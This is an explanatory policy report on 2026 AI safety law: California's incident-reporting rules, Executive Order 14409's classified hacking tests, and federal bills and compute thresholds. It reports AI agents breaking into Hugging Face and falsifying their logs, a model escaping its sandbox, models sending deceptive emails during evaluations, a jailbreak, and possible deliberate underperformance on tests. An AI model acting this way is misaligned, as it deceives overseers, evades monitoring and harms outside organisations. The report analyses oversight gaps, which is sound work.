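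The review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated the incident. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

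Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, none of which triggered California's reporting duty. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
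- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the breach with each of them. The clauses on stolen weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require actual harm. The breach injured nobody, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The loss-of-control clause has the oddest result, because OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days but the law required a report only if somebody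 was hurt.

The remaining ground for a report is deception, which requires several conditions to be met at once. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The finding about faked logs, published a month later, makes it much easier to show that this condition was met.

The exception for tests can be read in two ways. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better. They point out that the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking.

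The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury or destruction. After the outside review, someone could reasonably answer that the clause was written for warnings like this one, in which hundreds of agents jointly attacked a company while falsifying their logs. But a developer has to decide whether to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, usually before anyone outside has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to know how serious an event was before it has to send the report that would help the state find out. Even then, the report has to include little more than a date and a short summary.

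New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours doesn't close the gap, because it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. This could mean either that the incident was not serious enough or that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case they were not "frontier models" and the incident clause did not apply to them.

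Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of danger that requires a report. She may instead have meant the compute threshold, since outside analysts thought at the time that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. Either way, she was describing the situation in 2025, not the models that attacked Hugging Face.

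No public compute total exists for GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, which makes it less safe to assume, as most people would have a year earlier, that OpenAI's best models were above it. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore rule out the compute explanation.

Still, the evidence favours the narrow definition of an incident as the explanation. Arnold and Llerena treat both models as frontier models and attribute the difficulty entirely to the incident clause. The committee's background paper describes the 10^26 threshold without suggesting that OpenAI's models fell below it. A spokesperson for the emergency office also focused on incidents rather than model size, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company was involved in a security incident. OpenAI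 later asked for changes to the law that would widen its coverage of models in development, but not for a lower compute threshold.

The incident clause alone is also enough to explain the result. If California had set the threshold at 10^25 and left the clause unchanged, officials would have reached the same conclusion. If it had kept the threshold at 10^26 but made every break-in by a frontier model reportable, OpenAI would have had to report the breach, provided the models exceeded that threshold.

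That proviso could cause problems in a future case because the law classifies each model separately, and this attack involved agents running on at least two. If the unreleased model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer, a duty to report deception might depend on which model's agents had falsified the logs.

### What the operation count leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same training compute when it answered customers as when it attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran it differently. Customers used the model with safety filters, while the agents in the test had none and could act for days without a person approving each step. Training compute also stays the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or a thousand that can leave messages for one another. In Anthropic's three cases, the models reached the internet because of a mistake in setting up the test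 environment, which no measure of the model itself would have revealed.

An operation count also doesn't show whether a company is using a model before releasing it. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often under fewer safeguards than customers. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI to speed up their research. A law that applies only after release would then miss the most capable systems for longer.

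SB 53 covers internal use to some extent. According to the National Law Review, large developers must send the emergency office an assessment of the risks from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the California Legislature exempted the assessments from the state's public records law. The public would therefore not know if OpenAI had warned officials that its agents could escape from a test.

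A compute threshold can help the state decide which companies to question about internal use, but the state then has to rely on their answers. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The following month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for new models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

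California can investigate without an incident report. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the breach and later subpoenaed the company for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But Bonta knew to ask because Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI also notified European authorities, though the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either.

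### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

He has a good case on the definition of an incident. SB 1047 required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of controls. An event could qualify without any injury or any deception by the model. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not increase the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, but it would have had fewer ways to avoid reporting.

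SB 1047, like SB 53, applied only to models above 10^26 operations, so neither would have covered OpenAI's models if they were below that threshold. Wiener's claim is wrong in that case, but probably right if the incident clause was the only obstacle.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, also claimed that SB 1047's mandatory audits and safety measures could have helped prevent such incidents. This is harder to judge. An auditor might have followed up the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May, but could easily have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would have helped little, since Hugging Face had ended the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it. The bill's limits on risky uses exempted training and reasonable evaluation, according to the California Legislature,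 so they would probably not have stopped the test.

Newsom's office defended its record by noting that he had signed SB 53, which it described as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That defense is partly fair, because the law provides for a yearly review. The emergency office also has a point that the state does not need a report of every stolen password at an AI company. But the attacker in this case was the company's own model, and escape from a developer's control is one of the dangers SB 53 was written to address. ARI recalled that Newsom himself had said the law "does a little, not enough".

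### Proposals to close the gap

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the changes would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen their own security throughout development.

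OpenAI's proposed definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it may be too narrow. The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for that breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. That model got past OpenAI's controls but apparently not anyone else's, so the definition might not cover it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case the definition would not clearly cover, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The applications did no damage, but a regulator would want to know that a model had mistaken a live government system for a practice one.

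Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. To keep the burden low, they suggest periodic reports for most events and a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response. They would also give an agency the power to revise the list and investigate.

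Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, said expensive monitoring could protect established developers from competition, though he accepted that it might also be necessary. The compute threshold limits this problem by exempting start-ups that train only small models.

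Newsom addressed the subject on 18 September in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November after consulting four outside experts.

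*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

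These headline proposals mostly concern what companies do with models, including before release, and none sets a new compute threshold. That fits the view that the incident clause was the main weakness in July. The standards are supposed to apply to "all AI companies", which taken literally would include developers below the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the governor's announcement also describes the independent oversight as being for "powerful AI models", so legislators would still need a way to decide which models qualify.

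*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would leave the present incident clause in force until 2028. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that an urgent bill, which could take effect sooner, needs a two-thirds vote.

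## Executive Order 14409 and categories set by capability tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns models that are good at hacking, on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The order creates a category called "covered frontier model" and sets no compute threshold for it. Officials decide which models belong to the category by testing them, and both the tests and the qualifying score are classified.

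The order followed Anthropic's April preview of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find very complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands by June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern in Washington, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed the signing in May because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The version he signed less than two weeks later allowed 30 days.

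### What section 3 sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The departments were the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), and they had to consult others, including NIST. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

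The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. This period comes before the release to partners, not the public release as some news reports said, so the public may wait longer.

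The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, a bank with early access to a powerful model can find and repair weaknesses in its software before criminals have a similar one. Under another section, the government's cybersecurity agency must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The category therefore identifies models the government wants defenders to use as well as models it fears.

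Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only how officials may read section 3, not their powers under other laws. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system through this order anyway, since the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

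Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. That is probably right for models already on sale, which the agency can test as any other customer could, but it can hardly test an unreleased model that the developer won't hand over.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5, the company's leading public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable one. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. A US official confirmed that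 the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government did not publish it.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. If that is accurate, the government withdrew a model over an ability that competing models also had, but officials have not published their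 side.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared its broad launch in July.

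*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but it had a strong reason to, because a competitor had just lost its best product for 18 days. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

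The Biden administration's export rule for model weights at least had a compute threshold that companies could check in advance. The June 2026 directive named two models from one company and set out no general test.

### What is known about the definition

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline but would not reveal its contents, The Next Web reported. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The public knows about the definition only through people briefed on those meetings.

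*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

This definition is broader than the order's in one respect, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, whereas the order's tests cover only hacking. It is narrower in other respects, because it excludes open models and requires a model to be "state-of-the-art", while the order does neither. If officials take "state-of-the-art" literally, a model could leave the category when better ones appear, as under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

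The exclusion of open models is a serious gap because a voluntary review might have reached American open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw after release. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. But a voluntary review would probably not have reached those anyway, since their developers have little reason to hand them to the NSA.

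The framework may not have been final in August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask for the criteria. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

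### Comparison with the dual-use foundation model

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | more than 10^26 training operations | a score on classified tests of hacking |
| When a developer can know | before training, from the planned size and data | once there is a model to test, if officials share the result |
| Who decides | the company, by calculation | the director of the NSA |
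| Who can check | anyone who knows the model's size and training data | officials with access to the tests |
| Dangers named | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | cyberattacks |
| Consequence | mandatory reports | voluntary early access |

A developer may learn its status somewhat earlier than the table suggests. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, describes the benchmarks as ones industry may use to assess its own models. If companies could run the tests themselves, they could repeat them during training. But the order only provides for officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

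The 2023 definition required broad training data and a wide range of uses, and the 2026 order requires neither. Under its text, a program that only finds software flaws could be a covered frontier model, while a model that surpassed people at most intellectual work but was mediocre at hacking could not. So far the models best at hacking have been general ones such as Mythos, so a hacking test may also pick out many of the most general systems, but only as long as hacking ability and generality remain correlated.

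The definition also no longer includes loss of control. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since the Biden order from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled hackers, so the NSA's tests might well have flagged the models behind them. But a hacking test measures whether a model can break into a system, and the incident was alarming because the agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. The tests would miss a model with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to resist its developer.

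A presidential memorandum that Trump issued three days after the order does mention control. It directs national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies to what the government uses and does not affect which models count as covered.

### Capability tests as legal triggers

A hacking test measures the capability that worries officials, however the developer built the model. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute threshold at that level would have missed models that a good test would have caught. Test results also allow comparisons between models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Running both models on the same tasks could have largely settled that argument, which training compute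 could not have done.

The main drawback of setting categories by capability tests is that the tests can come late. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, although the order allows earlier tests. By then a developer may have been using the model internally for months. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent what followed. The developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the 30 days, but this restricts internal use only at the end of development.

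Results also depend on how hard the testers try, especially how much computation they let a model use. With a threshold score of 50 percent, a model like those in the tests Ord examined could qualify with one inference budget but not with a hundredth of it. An attacker with more time or money than the NSA's testers could then get better results from the model than its official score suggests.

Fable 5 is a related example from 2026. Before its launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works very broadly, but the government later acted on a narrow one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one. The order doesn't specify whether officials should test models with their safeguards on or off. With safeguards on,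 a dangerous model might score low until someone discovered how to bypass them. Testing with safeguards off avoids this problem and is closer to the 2023 definition, which disregarded safeguards.

Models can also recognise tests. The agents that searched Hugging Face for answers evidently understood that they were in a test and what would improve their score, although the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications did not recognise that it was using a live system. Those models were trying to succeed, but a model that aimed to avoid restrictions would have a reason to fail on purpose. Neither incident is evidence that a model has done so, but the possibility makes a low score less reassuring. The falsified logs at OpenAI are a reason to doubt the records of a test as well as its result.

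Testing a model's hacking ability can harm people outside the test, a risk that counting training operations doesn't carry. In July 2026, during cyber evaluations at the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reported that these included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. In a separate case, a contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's system. A government that bases its rules on hacking tests will need to run many of them, with better containment than these had.

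Secrecy makes all these weaknesses harder to correct. The test questions have good reason to be secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers difficult, but that reason is much weaker for the threshold and the procedure. Austin and Barsky point out in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) that classification limits what developers can learn about where the threshold lies. A company that disagrees with its result can't repeat the test. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. An EU provider, by contrast, can calculate its own compute and submit evidence that its model doesn't belong in the upper category.

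Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when it had only oral evidence to answer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that only a handful of firms attended the August briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. ARI objected that the rules can't protect the public if only technology companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Officials could address much of this criticism by publishing the threshold and the procedure, keeping the test questions secret, and letting experts with security clearance review disputed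 results.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, such as a spam filter. In ordinary use, superintelligence means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is a stronger claim than AGI.

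The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, Dickey noted in *AI by any other name*. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until about 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. On 6 December, Giella still gave the old definition.

The official term, "Super Intelligence", covers all AI, so it can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and developers take on no duty by building a system it describes. In practice it mostly causes confusion. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the administration's definition would include spam filters. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, except when referring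 to frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. Applying that exception would require a test of how close a model is to superintelligence, and there is no more agreement on such a test than on one for AGI.

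## The 2026 dispute over federal thresholds and rival measures

Unlike the classified framework under Executive Order 14409, a federal statute would have to state publicly which models it covers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft covered models that large developers had trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the three state laws and in the main bill then before Congress.

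### Anthropic's draft bill

Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

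Anthropic's reason for the lower number became clearer with McCandlish's disclosure in December, since a federal law with the states' threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released that year. Efficiency gains also support a lower threshold. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP in late 2025 achieved about as much as 10^26 had in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, so Anthropic's figure is mostly an update of the old one.

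Despite the bill's lower threshold, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would need no licence and that officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

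The draft only partly fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter, because officials could do little about a model that tests showed was dangerous unless the danger was also imminent.

### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the threshold almost at once. He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He expected small developers to struggle with costs that large laboratories could easily absorb.

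Training compute of 10^27 FLOP is plausible for the very largest models. Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 was 1.3 × 10^27, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.5 billion at the middle of Denain and Wu's price ranges. But that much compute is not typical of leading models. A rule for models near 10^27 FLOP would have exempted the Claude models below 10^26 that advanced the frontier.

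Sacks is right that many more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At the same prices, the final run would cost about $25 million (range $12 million to $56 million). Including experiments, in the proportions Denain and Wu found at three companies, would bring a developer's spending on research compute to roughly $110 million to $260 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

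The draft applies only to large developers, which answers much of this objection. A start-up that trained one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt until it grew. Sacks's case is stronger for companies that are already large but far from the frontier. For example, an online marketplace with $10 billion in revenue might spend $50 million training a shopping assistant with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have the same duties as Anthropic if the law measured size by revenue alone, but would be exempt if the law also required $1 billion of spending on AI. The size test Congress chooses could therefore matter more to Silicon Valley than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

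Start-ups that fine-tune open-weight models could also come under the rules if a law added the original developer's compute to theirs, as California's law does on one reading. A federal law would need something like the EU's one-third rule to avoid this.

His word "eventually" also matters, because the cost of 10^25 operations falls as chips improve. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests how quickly the number of models above that level could grow. An exemption for small developers would slow the growth in regulated companies, but it would not help a successful start-up whose revenue rises while its models remain well behind the best.

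### What the federal bills cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes a national standard that would replace certain state laws and include audits for frontier developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists defined terms much like California's, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

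The draft's general definition of artificial intelligence comes closer to AGI in its wording, because it includes systems "designed to think or act like a human" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). But Congress has used that phrase since 2018 to describe AI in general, and the definition gives neural networks as an example, so the phrase cannot single out the most capable models.

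Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four other members. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) says that a developer's duties would depend on its size. The bill's text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*) follows California in defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and test results don't affect whether a model is covered.

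The size tiers differ more from California's. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer enters the large tier with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures. The thresholds for the very large tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested the same $1 billion spending trigger. But the bill also requires revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product would apparently fall below the large tier.

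The FRONTIER Act would use compute to determine which developers it covers and developer size to determine their obligations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. The Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by rule, so the argument between Anthropic and Sacks could continue there after the bill passed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes an advantage of having Congress provide a definition with the authority of a statute while an agency keeps the technical details current. Because the agency generally cannot override the statutory definition, Congress has to explicitly grant it the power to change a number.

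By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger bills had appeared. Hashim and colleagues found the same basic structure in all three. A regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. A press release carried by Targeted News Service described its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Covering a harmless model by mistake would do more harm than under the other bills, because the model would have to wait for a licence. If Congress adopts this approach, it will need to define advanced models much more carefully than it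 would for a reporting law.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's subject as "frontier artificial intelligence" and calls the bill a floor for state laws. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. This testing would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

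The SAFE AI Act would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include compute. So far, companies that cross 10^26 operations have taken on duties, but a compute limit under the Act might require them to stop before reaching a set amount, which no earlier American threshold did. Most of the Act's measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months.

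The table compares the drafts. Dashes mark points that the summaries named above leave open.

| Bill | Compute | Capability | Company size | Who may adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | – | – | defines "large frontier developer" | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | over 10^26 | general design, with no test score | large: $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; very large: $5 billion and $10 billion | Commerce Department, by rule |
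| Anthropic's draft, October | from 10^25 | imminent danger needed to block a model | large developers | – |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | regulator may limit inputs | regulator may limit growth; models must meet federal standards | – | the Center sets the limits |
| MONITOR Act, December | – | approval before release | – | – |

### Perplexity as a limit

A law that limits the growth of capabilities needs a way to measure them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. It is another way of writing the loss that scaling laws predict:

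perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.87 and the perplexity to 2.4.

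OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, or typical probabilities of 37 and 47 percent for the correct token. This modest change covers most of the distance between an early chatbot and a system that does original mathematics, so regulators would have to measure small differences accurately.

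Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss has a large advantage over a compute threshold because, if a developer finds a method that halves the compute needed, its operation count falls but its loss stays the same. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz was unsure that perplexity was exactly right, but thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A developer can also measure loss during pre-training and forecast it beforehand, which is impossible for most tests of what a finished model can do.

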